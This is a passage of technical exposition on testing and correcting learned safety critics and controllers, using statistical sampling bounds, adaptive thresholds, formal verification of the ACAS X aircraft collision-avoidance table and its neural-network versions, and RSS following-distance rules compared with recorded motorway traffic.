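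One successful run shows only that the policy survives the disturbances that occurred in that run. More runs allow engineers to put an upper limit on the failure rate. If the policy fails with probability p, the chance that n independent runs all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. This is below 5% whenever p is more than about 3/n, so n runs without a failure show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most about 3/n. The limit is 1% after 300 such runs and 0.1% after about 3,000. A failure rate of 0.1% is the highest acceptable when a failure does a thousand times as much harm as a success does good. If one of the runs fails, engineers need about 4,700 runs in total to establish the same 0.1% limit.

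The runs have to vary as real conditions do. Repeating an identical simulation 3,000 times adds nothing to the first run, and 3,000 crash-free runs on dry roads are no evidence about icy ones. If engineers sample roads in their real proportions, and one in fifty is too slippery for the car to stop, 150 runs have a 95% chance of including a crash.

Random runs are a slow way to find rarer failures. An adversarial search, also called *falsification*, uses an optimiser to look for the disturbances that bring the system closest to failure. With braking at 8 m/s², the car stops 10 metres short of the obstacle. The optimiser lowers the braking to 6 m/s², and the gap shrinks to 1.7 metres. On the third run, at 5 m/s², the car crashes. Engineers can then check whether any road the car must handle has so little grip.

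A search that finds nothing proves much less. The optimiser may have got stuck, or the engineers may have left the relevant disturbance out of the set it could try. The 3/n rule doesn't apply either, because the optimiser didn't choose its runs at random. Engineers therefore need both a search to find failures and a separate set of random runs to estimate an upper bound on the failure rate.

### Correcting a whole learned safe set

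Running 3,000 rollouts for each disputed state is impractical when there are thousands of them. Lin and Bansal (2022), in *Generating Formal Safety Assurances for High-Dimensional Reachability*, test all of a critic's safe ratings together. Their critic is a neural network that estimates the smallest margin to failure under the best available control, so every state with a value above zero should be safe. The network also supplies a policy. The procedure has four steps:

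1. Draw N states at random from those rated above the current threshold. At the start, the threshold is so low that every state qualifies.
2. Run the network's policy from each of them.
3. If any run fails, raise the threshold to the highest rating among the failed states and return to step 1.
4. If no run fails, stop, and treat only the states above the threshold as safe.

The theorem behind this comes from *scenario optimisation*, a method for replacing a requirement on infinitely many cases with the same requirement on a random sample. If the procedure stops at step 4 and

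N ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/β) + 1),

then with confidence 1 − β, at most a share ε of the remaining set is unsafe. The intuition is the same as for the 3/n rule: if more than a share ε of the set led to failure, a random sample of this size would almost certainly contain one. The theorem counts a state as a failure if the network's policy fails there, even if a better policy would succeed, so it errs towards caution.

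Lin and Bansal chose ε = 0.001 and β = 10⁻¹⁶, which requires 75,683 states per round. Their first example was a Dubins car, a standard test model that moves at constant speed and can only steer. The car travels at 0.6 m/s, turns at up to 1.1 radians per second and has to avoid a circle with a radius of 0.25 metres. They deliberately stopped training after 8,000 passes instead of the usual 100,000, so the critic rated some unsafe states as safe. The procedure finished in four rounds and raised the threshold to 0.3728. In a further check of a million states above this threshold, three failed.

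This correction shrank the safe set more than necessary because most of the critic's errors involved one heading of the car, while the higher threshold applied to every heading. The researchers then trained a second network to predict where the failures were worst, split the states into ten groups by this prediction, and found a threshold for each group, which enlarged the safe set by 35%.

With a fully trained critic, the threshold was −0.0016, which means the critic had been slightly too cautious, so the procedure enlarged its safe set. In a nine-dimensional problem with three cars, the procedure removed 26% of the set. None of these examples included disturbances, so a formal model that accounts for gusts or ice could correctly rule out many of the remaining states.

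The theorem also limits the unsafe share of the whole set, which can be very different from the unsafe share of the disputed states. Suppose 0.1% of the set is unsafe, and a formal model that catches every unsafe state forbids 1% of the set. All the unsafe states are then among the disputed ones and make up 10% of them. To get a useful limit on the unsafe share of the disputed states, engineers should draw the sample from those states.

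Repeated testing also needs care, because each new threshold gives a bad set another chance to pass. This hardly matters with β = 10⁻¹⁶, but if engineers tested ten bad sets at 95% confidence, the chance that at least one would pass could be as high as 40%.

### Tolerating a few failures

A single badly overrated state can force the threshold up and remove many safe states. Lin and Bansal (2023), in *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction*, therefore allow some failures in the sample. If k of N random states fail, the unsafe share is at most ε with confidence 1 − β, provided that

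Σ (from i = 0 to k) C(N, i) εⁱ(1 − ε)^(N−i) ≤ β,

where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i states from N. The left side is the probability of seeing k failures or fewer if the true failure rate were ε. With k = 0 it reduces to (1 − ε)ᴺ, which gives the 3/n rule again.

In the three-car problem, the researchers found 731 failures among 3,684,118 sampled states, so at least 99.979% of the set is safe, with 90% confidence. Lowering the guarantee from 99.999% to 99.974% enlarged the verified set by about 45% but allowed 26 times as many unsafe states per million.

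The paper proves that conformal calibration, which works by ranking outcomes, gives the same result. Suppose engineers run rollouts from 999 random states and then draw one more state in the same way. Each of the 1,000 states is equally likely to have the worst outcome. If the first 999 all succeed, the new one can fail only by being the worst, so the chance of 999 successes followed by a failure is at most one in a thousand. This bound is an average over all the samples the engineers might have drawn. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 0.1% based on the sample they actually drew, they need about 3,000 runs without a failure.

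### Getting by with fewer samples

Rollouts can take a lot of resources, especially on real hardware. *Active Calibration of Reachable Sets Using Approximate Pick-to-Learn* (Deglurkar, Smith and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that repeatedly picks a state near the predicted boundary between safe and unsafe, runs a rollout there and updates the prediction. Choosing states this way breaks the assumption of random sampling, so the program also keeps a separate random set of about 100 labelled states and uses conformal calibration on that set to determine when it can stop.

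They tested this on a simulated race between two drones. The method generally used fewer samples than Lin and Bansal's methods and achieved a better balance between admitting unsafe states and excluding safe ones. But its guarantee was weaker. It limited errors to about 10% of states when two of the twelve dimensions varied and 21% when four did. The tightest version of Lin and Bansal's method used more samples but limited errors to 0.3–1% and 1.5%. However, the new method's limit also counts safe states rated as unsafe, while theirs counts only unsafe states rated as safe. The comparison leaves out runs in which the new method needed more than 70 rounds.

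*From Global to Local* (Smith, Deglurkar and colleagues, 2026) starts with a rough test of the whole state space and refines it during flight. The rough test uses 158 samples, enough for an error limit of 10% at 99.9% confidence. When the drone is outside the region that passed, the program finds the nearest point on the region's edge and draws a ball around that point. It then runs rollouts from 158 random states in the ball. If any fail, it shrinks the ball to exclude them and repeats the test with new states. If a whole batch succeeds and the drone is inside the ball, the learned policy stays in control. Otherwise a conventional planner takes over.

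A local test like this suits a disputed state better than a limit on the whole set, because its samples come from nearby. Over 500 starting states, the system won races safely more often than any alternative the researchers tried. But a 10% error limit is a hundred times the 0.1% that might be needed when a failure would be severe. The limit also applies to states drawn at random from the ball, which may differ from those the drone meets. The full calculation took 126 milliseconds on average, longer than the 100 milliseconds the drone had to choose each new action.

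### What random samples can miss

Lin and Bansal's formula gives the same sample count, 75,683, in three dimensions as in nine, because it limits only the volume of the unsafe part, not its shape or position. If the state space is a cube, a smaller cube with 0.1% of its volume is a tenth as wide in three dimensions but 46% as wide in nine. A nine-dimensional set can therefore pass the test while containing an unsafe region that extends almost halfway across the state space along every axis.

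Liu, Tabbara and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability*, asked how many samples it would take to leave no such gaps. They studied the set of states that a system can reach after a time T. An estimate is accurate to within r if every reachable state is within a distance r of the estimate, and every state in the estimate is within r of a reachable one. They proved that if

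N < (e^(nLT) Rⁿ / (2^(n+1) rⁿ)) × ln(1/(2δ)),

then for any method based on independent random samples, there is at least one system on which it misses this accuracy with probability greater than δ. Here n is the number of dimensions, R measures the size of the starting set, and L limits how quickly nearby paths can separate.

With R = 1, r = 0.1, LT = 1 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives about 210 samples in two dimensions, 7.3 million in six and 46 trillion in twelve, as in the drone race. These are worst cases, and a particular system may need far fewer. The proof also concerns reachable states, whereas a critic's safe set contains starting states, but a limit on volume leaves the same kind of gap in both.

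Adversarial sampling reduces error faster than random sampling, but both need many more samples as the number of dimensions grows. In experiments with a simulated robot arm, Liu and colleagues compared random starting states with states chosen by an adversarial search. In four dimensions, the fitted trends imply that halving the error takes about 12 times as many random samples, or 7 times as many adversarial ones. In eight dimensions, the figures are 65 and 23. The search chose starting states, not disturbances, so these results don't measure how well falsification works for a single disputed state. The formal model's witness is a useful starting point for that test because it already specifies a state and a course of events.

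### Adjusting the threshold during operation

A threshold that passed every test can become wrong when conditions change. In *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026) adjust the threshold at every step. The critic first rates the action the task policy proposes. One step later, the program updates the rating using the new observation. If the first rating was 10 and the updated one is 7, the shortfall is 3. The program records these shortfalls and raises the threshold by a safety margin large enough to cover most of them. If an action's rating is below the raised threshold, a learned backup policy takes over.

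The proportion of shortfalls the margin should cover also changes. The program tries to keep the long-run share of uncovered shortfalls at a target α. It starts with a working value α₁ and updates it at each step t:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + λ(α − errₜ),

where errₜ is 1 if the last shortfall exceeded the margin and 0 otherwise. With α = 0.2 and λ = 0.05, an uncovered shortfall lowers the working value by 0.04, which usually widens the margin. Each covered one raises it by 0.01. Four covered shortfalls therefore cancel out one uncovered one, which keeps the long-run rate near one in five. After 1,000 steps, the theorem puts the rate within 1.7 percentage points of the target. After 100 steps, it could still be 17 points away.

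In the first experiment, a simulated car steered past two obstacles using camera images. The researchers compared the adaptive threshold with a fixed one, under normal conditions and with random changes to speed and steering. These are averages over 16 runs of about 600 steps:

| Conditions | Steps rated unsafe (fixed / adaptive) | Steps under the backup policy (fixed / adaptive) |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1.2 / 0.0 | 10.2 / 22.3 |
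| Random speed | 3.8 / 2.0 | 13.9 / 22.2 |
| Random steering | 4.8 / 1.7 | 18.4 / 25.7 |
| Both | 3.4 / 2.4 | 18.2 / 25.7 |

In a harder driving task, the adaptive threshold cut unsafe steps from 140 to 36 per 1,000, and the car reached about as many goals as with a fixed threshold. With either threshold, it reached only about a fifth as many goals as with no filter.

The main weakness of these results is that "unsafe" means a low rating from the critic itself. The researchers didn't count collisions, so an overoptimistic critic would make both filters look safer than they were. The updated rating also depends on the same critic.

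### Measuring the world model's error

In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) show how this check can fail. They trained a world model and a critic on images of a car driving at normal speed. In the test, part of the track was slippery, and the car went 1.5 times as fast there. The shortfall that Huriot and colleagues use stayed at zero for several steps after the car entered the slippery area, so the threshold didn't rise and the car hit an obstacle. The critic had learned from the world model's predictions, so its ratings could be consistent with each other even when the model was wrong about the car.

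Cao and Bansal instead compare the world model's prediction directly with the next observation. Their filter works as follows:

1. The world model predicts the next latent, its compressed description of the scene.
2. After the next observation arrives, the encoder calculates the latent again, and the program measures the distance between the two.
3. The program uses the recent distances to set a radius, with the same adaptive rule as above and a fixed upper limit.
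4. It searches all latents within this radius of the next prediction for the one with the lowest safety value.
5. If this lowest value is at or below the threshold, the backup policy takes over.

Suppose the threshold is 0.15 and the critic gives the predicted latent a value of 0.5. While the model is predicting well, the radius is small and the lowest value nearby might be 0.4, so the task continues. After a few bad predictions, the radius grows and the lowest value might fall to 0.1, so the backup policy takes over. The prediction error rose sharply as soon as the car entered the slippery area, and the filter steered the car away in time.

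The researchers also tested the method on a real robot arm that had to tip a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. They replayed recorded throws, some of which had failed, and counted how many failures each filter prevented. All the filters worked reasonably well under normal conditions. When the camera images arrived ten steps late, the new filter prevented twice as many failures as the next best. In a simulated task, an arm had to place a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. The new filter had the highest success rate after the researchers disturbed the world model's timing. A rival filter that avoids unfamiliar states had fewer failures but often left the task unfinished.

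The theorem for this method limits how often the prediction error exceeds the radius, but it doesn't limit crashes. With the settings for the real arm, it guarantees with 75% probability that the error exceeds the radius on at most 45% of steps, plus a term that shrinks as the run gets longer. The evidence for the method is therefore mostly experimental. The method also reacts only to errors that have already occurred. If a car has been driving on dry asphalt, the radius will still be small when the car reaches the first patch of ice.

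### Disagreement among critics as a warning

Engineers can also train several critics and look for states where their predictions differ. *BCPPO* (Hou, Chen and Rui, 2026) tested in August whether these differences reveal gaps in the training data. It trained five critics to predict future cost, each with different starting weights and a different random sample of the data, and measured the spread of their predictions.

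For 15 fixed policies, they retrained the critics after removing one region of the data and, for comparison, after removing the same amount of data without targeting that region. They then used the *AUC* to measure how well the spread identified the missing region. The AUC is the probability that a random state from the missing region has a wider spread than a random state from elsewhere, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Removing the region raised the AUC by 0.168 in one comparison and 0.099 in another. Against critics trained with artificial noise, the gains were 0.126 and 0.110.

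The gains are modest. If the AUC had started at 0.5, the spread would still misrank about a third of such pairs after a gain of 0.168. Hou and colleagues don't treat the spread as a probability of error. They warn that critics can agree because they share a bias, or disagree because training was unstable.

The warning can fail completely, as it did on Cao and Bansal's slippery track. One of the filters they tested used disagreement among several predictors of the next latent. The disagreement was no higher inside the slippery area than outside it, and it stayed below the alarm level until the car crashed. It probably stayed low because the training data contained plenty of driving in the same places at normal speed, even though the car now behaved differently there.

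High disagreement is therefore a good reason to test a disputed state early. Low disagreement is no reason to skip the test.

### Repairing the critic

Engineers can add failures confirmed by rollouts to the critic's training data. This is especially useful for states that a shield has kept the agent out of.

In their 2023 paper, Lin and Bansal retrain the critic on the rollout results of random states, both successes and failures. An error that makes a state look too safe counts a thousand times as much as an equal error in the cautious direction. They save several versions of the network during retraining and keep the one whose highest rating for any failed state in a separate set of examples is lowest. Then they test the retrained critic again and look for the largest set of states that is at least 99.99% safe.

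| Task | Verified volume before repair | After repair |
|---|---|---|
| Three cars avoiding each other | 0.782 | 0.800 |
| Rocket landing | 0.334 | 0.366 |
| Rocket landing with no-go zones | 0 | 0.19 |

Repair made the most difference where the original critic was worst. In the last task, no threshold had met the required standard.

The second test needs new random states. The repaired critic has learned the outcomes of the old ones, so its ratings will be more accurate on those states than elsewhere. Repair doesn't change the policy, so the critic learns where this policy fails and may give a low rating to a state from which a better policy would recover. If engineers then train the policy against the repaired critic, the policy will tend to find the critic's remaining errors, and the engineers will have to test the critic again.

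More data can't fix a critic that lacks the necessary input. If it receives only speed and distance, it can't distinguish slippery roads from dry ones, however many crashes engineers add to its training data. They would have to give it a measurement of grip or choose a stricter threshold.

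## What did comparing aircraft collision advice with proved safe regions find?

Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015) compared a real safety system's table of values with a formal proof, point by point, in *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*. The US Federal Aviation Administration was developing ACAS X to replace the collision avoidance system on large passenger aircraft. When two aircraft get too close, it tells the pilot to climb, to descend, or to avoid one of the two. The researchers checked a development version called run 13 and worked closely with the system's designers, who could often explain why the table and the proof disagreed.

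### A critic that nobody trained

ACAS X chooses its advice from a table of scores. Each score is a value estimate for giving a particular piece of advice, called an *advisory*, in a particular situation. A near collision counts as a large negative reward, and issuing an advisory counts as a small one because pilots won't accept a system that keeps interrupting them.

The designers calculated the scores by dynamic programming. Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, give the rule for a simplified, open-source version. All scores start at zero, and the program repeatedly updates them:

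Q(s, a) ← R(s, a) + γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) max Q(s′, a′).

Here R is the immediate reward, T is the probability that advisory a leads from situation s to situation s′, and the sum covers every s′. This is the Q-learning target, computed from known probabilities instead of experience. The table therefore closely resembles a learned critic, but without sampling noise or gaps in training data. It can still be wrong if the probabilities are wrong or the grid of situations is too coarse.

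The table's scores are also averages over possible outcomes, weighted by probability. In the simplified version, an aircraft with no advisory accelerates at the middle of its range with probability 0.5, and at each extreme with probability 0.25. Three seconds in a row of the strongest downward acceleration therefore have a weight of only 1/64. A worst-case proof has to cover those three seconds however unlikely they are.

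The highest score doesn't mean an option is safe either, because every option may be bad. Julian, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2019), in *Verifying Aircraft Collision Avoidance Neural Networks Through Linear Approximations of Safe Regions*, noticed that their own simplified table tended to advise "clear of conflict", meaning that no action is needed, when a near collision was imminent and unavoidable. This is probably because an alert would add a small penalty without preventing the near collision.

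### What the proof guarantees

Two aircraft have a near collision when they come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. For each advisory, Jeannin and colleagues worked out a *safe region*, the set of positions and speeds from which following that advisory can't lead to a near collision.

Suppose an aircraft is flying level and is advised to climb at 1,500 feet per minute (25 feet per second) or more. In the model, the pilot accelerates upwards at no less than a quarter of gravity (about 8 ft/s²) until the aircraft reaches that rate. After t seconds, the slowest climb that complies has gained about 4t² feet if t is at most 3.1, and about 25t − 39 feet if t is larger. If the other aircraft, called the *intruder*, is flying level and starts at the same height, this climb takes 5.6 seconds to get 100 feet above it. The advisory is safe if the two aircraft will stay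 more than 500 feet apart horizontally for at least that long. A faster climb only increases the vertical separation.

Pilots also need time to react. If the aircraft flies level during a three-second delay, the 5.6 seconds become 8.6. But the model lets the pilot accelerate in either direction during the delay, at up to a third of gravity. If the aircraft accelerates downwards for those three seconds, it needs about 17 seconds to get clear.

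Jeannin and colleagues used the theorem prover KeYmaera to prove that no near collision occurs if every advisory satisfies its safe-region condition. They proved two forms of the condition equivalent. One form refers to all future times, which made the safety proof easier. The other uses only the current positions and speeds, so a computer can check a table entry with simple arithmetic instead of predicting every possible flight path.

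The proof assumes that the intruder flies in a straight line at constant speed, that the aircraft with ACAS X doesn't turn, and that the system has exact values for all positions and speeds. It also requires each advisory to be safe even if the pilot follows it forever.

### Fifteen billion conflicts

The table has 648,591,384,375 points, one for each combination of values of seven quantities, including the height difference, the vertical speeds and the previous advisory. Jeannin and colleagues counted a conflict when the table's advisory failed its safe-region condition and some other advisory would have passed. They found 15,160,434,734 conflicts (2.3% of the points) with a three-second delay and 15,639,730,729 (2.4%) with an immediate response.

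The comparison did not count a point as a wrong choice by the table if every advisory failed there. For example, no advice can keep two aircraft apart if they are flying head-on at the same height and are already too close to manoeuvre. The published results group these points with the safe ones, so the remaining 97.7% is not the share of points where the proof supports the table's advice.

A second paper, *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016), reports the same check on about 196 billion points where the previous advisory was "clear of conflict". Depending on the assumed delay and acceleration, 10.4 to 13.5 billion of these points had no provably safe advisory, not far below the number of conflicts. Some of these situations may still be survivable, because the conditions are sound but not exact.

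These figures also help explain why slower pilots produced fewer conflicts. With almost no acceleration allowed during the delay, conflicts fell from 15.38 billion for an immediate response to 14.79 billion for a five-second delay, while points with no safe advisory rose from 10.42 to 10.96 billion. The table's advice still failed at about 25.8 billion points in total, so it was no safer with slower pilots, but another advisory would have passed at fewer of those points.

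The number of conflicts is therefore a poor measure of danger. The 2.3% of table points can't be read as 2.3% of encounters, because the points aren't equally likely and the designers spaced them more closely where the aircraft are near each other. Some conflicts are also marginal. In one of the 2015 examples, the predicted near collision has a vertical separation of 99.84 feet, about two inches inside the limit.

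### Letting the system change its advice

The researchers turned many of the conflicts into simulated encounters and ran the full ACAS X system on them. The system resolved many of them by issuing a different advisory later. The formal model did not allow for this because it rejected any advisory that wouldn't be safe forever. Many of the witnesses were therefore spurious, in the sense used in the replay procedure described earlier.

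The designers had also told the researchers that the condition was too restrictive. Early in an encounter, there is often time to start with something mild, such as "do not climb", and give a stronger instruction only if the aircraft keep converging. Jeannin and colleagues therefore proved a new condition that allows one later correction. They call an advisory that meets it "safeable"; *correctable* is a plainer word. For an advisory to climb, the check works as follows:

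1. Find the lowest and highest paths the aircraft could take before a second advisory takes effect.
2. From the end of the lowest path, apply the strongest available climb. From the end of the highest path, apply the strongest available descent.
3. Accept the first advisory if the lowest path followed by the climb stays safely above the intruder throughout, or if the highest path followed by the descent stays safely below it.

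They tested 16 combinations of pilot delay and acceleration, which took about eight days on ten computers with 48 cores each. The three sets of results cover different points:

| Condition | Points checked | Conflicts | Share of points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe forever (2015) | 648.6 billion | 15.2–15.6 billion | 2.3–2.4% |
| Safe forever (2016) | About 196 billion, all with "clear of conflict" as the previous advisory | 14.8–15.5 billion | 7.5–7.9% |
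| Correctable (2016) | 648.6 billion | 32–899 million | 0.005–0.14% |

The first two rows have similar totals, which is odd because one check covered more than three times as many points. Nearly all the conflicts may arise when no advisory is active, or the checks may have differed in some other way. The fall in the last row can't be due to checking fewer points, because that check covered the whole table. Between the two 2016 rows, under the same assumptions, the number of conflicts fell by a factor of at least 17.

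The number of remaining conflicts depends heavily on what the pilot might do before responding. When the second advisory takes effect after seven seconds, there are 32 million conflicts if the pilot barely accelerates before responding, and 899 million if the pilot may accelerate at up to 0.5 g. Jeannin and colleagues say that such strong acceleration may be unrealistic. Data on how pilots fly before they respond would therefore help settle many of these disputes.

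### A wrong "do not climb" and a conflict that survived

Some conflicts exposed mistakes in the table. In one conflict from the 2015 paper, an aircraft is climbing at 50 feet per second. An intruder 4,000 feet ahead and 1,200 feet higher is descending at the same rate, and the horizontal gap is closing at 180 feet per second. If neither pilot does anything, the aircraft reach the same height after 12 seconds, while they are still more than 1,800 feet apart. When they pass each other about ten seconds later, the climbing aircraft is roughly 1,000 feet above the other.

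The table advises "do not climb". The pilot levels off after about six seconds, having gained 155 feet. The intruder descends, and the aircraft pass 67 feet apart vertically. Unless ACAS X changes its advice in time, it causes a near collision that wouldn't otherwise have happened.

Jeannin and colleagues inspected the table and traced the behaviour mainly to inaccurate estimates of horizontal timing, and the designers began to improve that part of the system. The 2016 paper describes a very similar case and reports that the ACAS X team had independently found the behaviour through simulation. Proof and simulation, which have different weaknesses, therefore led to the same conclusion.

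Another conflict remained even when the researchers allowed for a correction. An aircraft is descending at 2,000 feet per minute. An intruder 300 feet above it is descending at 3,000 feet per minute, and the two are 1,500 feet apart and closing at only 90 feet per second. The table's advisory is to maintain the descent. The pilot takes five seconds to respond to this advisory and seven seconds to respond to any second one.

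By then it is too late to climb out of the way. Descending faster doesn't work either, because the strongest advisory is for only 2,500 feet per minute and the intruder is still faster. The aircraft spend about seven seconds within 500 feet of each other horizontally, long enough for the intruder to come within 100 feet vertically. If the first advisory had been "do not descend" or "climb", the aircraft could have stayed apart. This witness allows almost no acceleration during the delay, so it doesn't depend on reckless flying.

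Jeannin and colleagues gave the designers a set of short test encounters based on the remaining conflicts. In the 2015 paper, they had also proposed three ways to use the safe regions in ACAS X itself. The designers could recalculate the table with a prohibitive penalty for advice outside the regions, add a similar penalty to the scores during flight, or put what amounts to a shield on the final advisory. The shield offers the strongest guarantee if the model's assumptions hold, but it adds another component to the system.

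### Conflicts the researchers tolerated, and the limits of the check

The researchers accepted some conflicts with the original condition in exchange for fewer alerts. In these cases, ACAS X waits and gives a stronger advisory later if necessary. The table is meant to balance safety against interruptions, while the proof covers only safety, so some disagreement was inevitable even if both were correct. The straight-line assumption can also be misleading, since an aircraft climbing or descending fast may be more likely to level off than to continue.

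The correctable condition is still too conservative in places. It requires one correction, chosen in advance, to work for every path the aircraft might take before the correction. The real system can wait to see which path the aircraft takes before choosing. For example, a further descent may be best if the aircraft has flown low, or a climb if it has flown high. Some of the remaining conflicts may therefore be false alarms.

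The comparison could also have missed dangers for other reasons. The researchers checked only the points stored in the table, but ACAS X blends the scores of neighbouring points during flight. An advisory that doesn't score best at any of those points can still score best between them. Jeannin and colleagues therefore call their comparison a thorough test of the table, not a verification. They also left out sensor errors, encounters with several intruders, and the adjustments ACAS X makes during flight, for example near the ground. They proved that a series of correctable advisories prevents near collisions, but they hadn't yet proved that a correctable advisory would always be available when the next one was due.

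### Neural networks in place of the table

The full table is too large for the computers on most aircraft, so researchers have trained neural networks to reproduce it. For their simplified vertical system, Julian and Kochenderfer replaced a 1.22-gigabyte table with nine networks that take up 103 kilobytes. Training penalised an error much more heavily if it could change which advisory scored highest. The networks chose the same advisory as the table 94.9% of the time.

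To find out whether the other 5% mattered, the researchers calculated every way an encounter could develop under the networks' advice. They proved the system safe within certain limits on how the aircraft accelerate, but when they relaxed those limits, some encounters became potentially unsafe.

Julian and colleagues instead tested a similar set of networks against the correctable regions. They used Reluplex, a program that either finds a counterexample, meaning an input for which a network breaks a given rule, or proves that none exists. They took the situations in which a network had a correctable option but could still go wrong, and divided them into 42,032 small regions. Reluplex found a counterexample in 3,957 of them, or 9.4%. In 2,605 of these, the network's advice was "clear of conflict". Some of the counterexamples were clearly bad advice, with an intruding aircraft at a similar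 height and only seconds away.

Many others arose where the network should switch from one advisory to another. Suppose that "climb" is correctable only on one side of a boundary and "descend" only on the other, and the two areas touch at a single point. The network passes the test only if it switches at exactly that point. A network only approximates the table, so its switch will be slightly off, and Reluplex will find the gap however small it is. Julian and colleagues concluded that the requirement was too strict.

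They proposed testing only situations where at least two advisories are correctable, so that a network could switch between them anywhere within a band instead of at a point. But this leaves out situations where only one advisory works, which is where a wrong choice matters most. The change would make the test easier to pass without making those situations safer.

The regions were also stricter than necessary because the networks don't receive the horizontal closing speed as an input. Julian and colleagues had to assume that it could be close to zero, in which case the aircraft might never move apart again horizontally. Reluplex can handle only straight lines, so the researchers had also replaced the curved edges of the regions with short straight segments. This approximation didn't cause the counterexamples. In the one network they tested for this, they found 1,476 counterexamples whether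 the segments covered two seconds or an eighth of a second.

In *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024) later checked whole regions with an exact proof. They examined eight networks for this kind of system, one for each previous advisory other than "clear of conflict". They considered only intruders in level flight and ignored "clear of conflict" advice, which had caused most of the counterexamples in the earlier study. The networks used after "do not climb" and "do not descend" were safe for unlimited time. The other six were unsafe, each with between 5,259 and 49,428 counterexample regions. In one case, a network's advice to descend led a climbing pilot into a near collision six seconds later.

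One of the two safe networks at first appeared unsafe because the approximate part of the method produced spurious counterexamples, which an exact check removed. But when the researchers let the intruder climb or descend, they found real counterexamples for both networks.

In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) avoid the network's errors in another way. They compare the network with the original table at every grid point and store the correct advisory wherever the two differ. In their best designs, the network is right at 97% or more of the points, so the list of corrections is short. The combined system is "100% correct" in the sense that it matches the table at every grid point. If the table contains a mistake like the wrong "do not climb", the combined system will reproduce it. The guarantee also doesn't cover situations between grid points.

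Unlike these networks, the controller that Genin, Papusha and colleagues tested in *Formal Verification of Neural Network Controllers for Collision-Free Flight* learned from experience. They used a simple two-dimensional game in which an intruder tries to intercept the aircraft, and divided the possible situations into 23.2 million cells. In 185,000 of these, which they call critical, the aircraft can be sure of escaping only if it acts correctly at once. They could prove the controller safe in 21,400 critical cells, about 12%, and found a counterexample in over 90% of the other critical cells.

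But only 9.9% of randomly sampled scenarios entered a critical cell, so a controller like this could do well on average while failing in most of the situations where its choice matters.

### Intruders that manoeuvre

The original proofs relied on assumptions that were too pessimistic about later advice and too optimistic about the intruder, which always flew straight. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer, 2021) removed the straight-flight assumption by treating an encounter as a game between two pilots. The intruder's pilot may be confused and increase the danger, so the other pilot needs a strategy that still avoids a collision.

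For a climb advisory, the pilot accelerates upwards at a + c until the aircraft is climbing fast enough relative to the intruder, where a is the acceleration the advisory normally requires and c is the intruder's maximum vertical acceleration. If a is a quarter of gravity and c is an eighth, the pilot needs three-eighths of gravity. The extra acceleration cancels out the most the intruder can produce. The proof therefore works only if the pilot's aircraft is more manoeuvrable than the intruder, because no pilot can guarantee escape from a more manoeuvrable aircraft.

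Cleaveland and colleagues proved this for vertical manoeuvres even when the system corrects its advice later. Their condition for a correctable advisory also requires that a suitable follow-up exists, which closes the gap in the 2016 proof. For an intruder that turns, they proved only the case of a single advisory that the pilot follows throughout. The counts of 32 to 899 million conflicts still apply only to intruders that fly straight.

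## What can human practice in driving and intensive care show about a disputed rule?

Engineers can also compare a disputed rule with what skilled people do. If drivers break a distance rule every day and rarely crash, the rule may be too conservative. Recordings of human drivers serve as rollouts of a human policy, and they cover more situations than most test programmes could. Researchers have made such comparisons for road traffic and for sepsis treatment in intensive care.

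### A formula for following distance

A car in the middle lane of a busy motorway can't rule out a crash, because the cars around it could all swerve into it. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, note that a rule against ever being in that position would keep the car parked. Working at the company Mobileye, they proposed *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (RSS), which covers only the worst behaviour that a careful driver would reasonably expect. One of its rules sets a minimum distance to the car ahead:

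d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − w²/(2B),

or zero if this is negative. Here v is the speed of the rear car and w the speed of the front car. The front car suddenly brakes at up to B. The rear car takes ρ seconds to respond, and in the worst case accelerates at a during that time. It then brakes at b or more. The first two terms give the distance it covers before braking, and the third gives its stopping distance from the higher speed it has reached. The last term is the front car's stopping distance.

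Suppose both cars are travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h), with ρ = 0.6 seconds, a = 5, b = 6 and B = 8 m/s². The rear car covers 18.9 metres before it brakes, reaches 33 m/s and needs another 90.8 metres to stop. The front car stops in 56.3 metres, so the minimum distance is about 53 metres. These parameters come from *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024), with b chosen to match a German rule of thumb that the gap in metres should be half the speed in km/h, which here gives 54 metres.

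*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) used a theorem prover to show that this distance prevents collisions and that no shorter distance is enough under the same assumptions. A dispute about the rule is therefore mostly a dispute about its parameters. If B were infinite, the rear car would have to treat the car ahead as stationary and leave 110 metres. Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, warn that allowing for the worst variation in roads and vehicles can make RSS much less permissive, and that in some situations RSS can't guarantee safety.

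A rear driver who is too close isn't necessarily at fault, since another car may have just cut in. Under RSS, the situation is dangerous, and after the response time the rear car must brake at a rate of at least b until the gap is safe again.

### How often ordinary traffic breaks the rule

*Temporal Logic Formalisation* applied the rule to highD, a set of drone recordings of German motorways. It found 99,656 pairs of cars that at some point violated both the required following distance and a similar sideways distance. *A Diversity Analysis of Safety Metrics Comparing Vehicle Performance* (Singh, Weng and colleagues, 2023) reports that the recordings contain no collisions.

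About two-thirds of these pairs were already too close when the recording began, or had been at a safe distance for less than 0.6 seconds. The other 32,398 started safe and became too close later. The violation lasted at least 0.6 seconds in 89% of them. In 29%, one car had moved into the other's lane, so some drivers who ended up too close had not chosen the gap.

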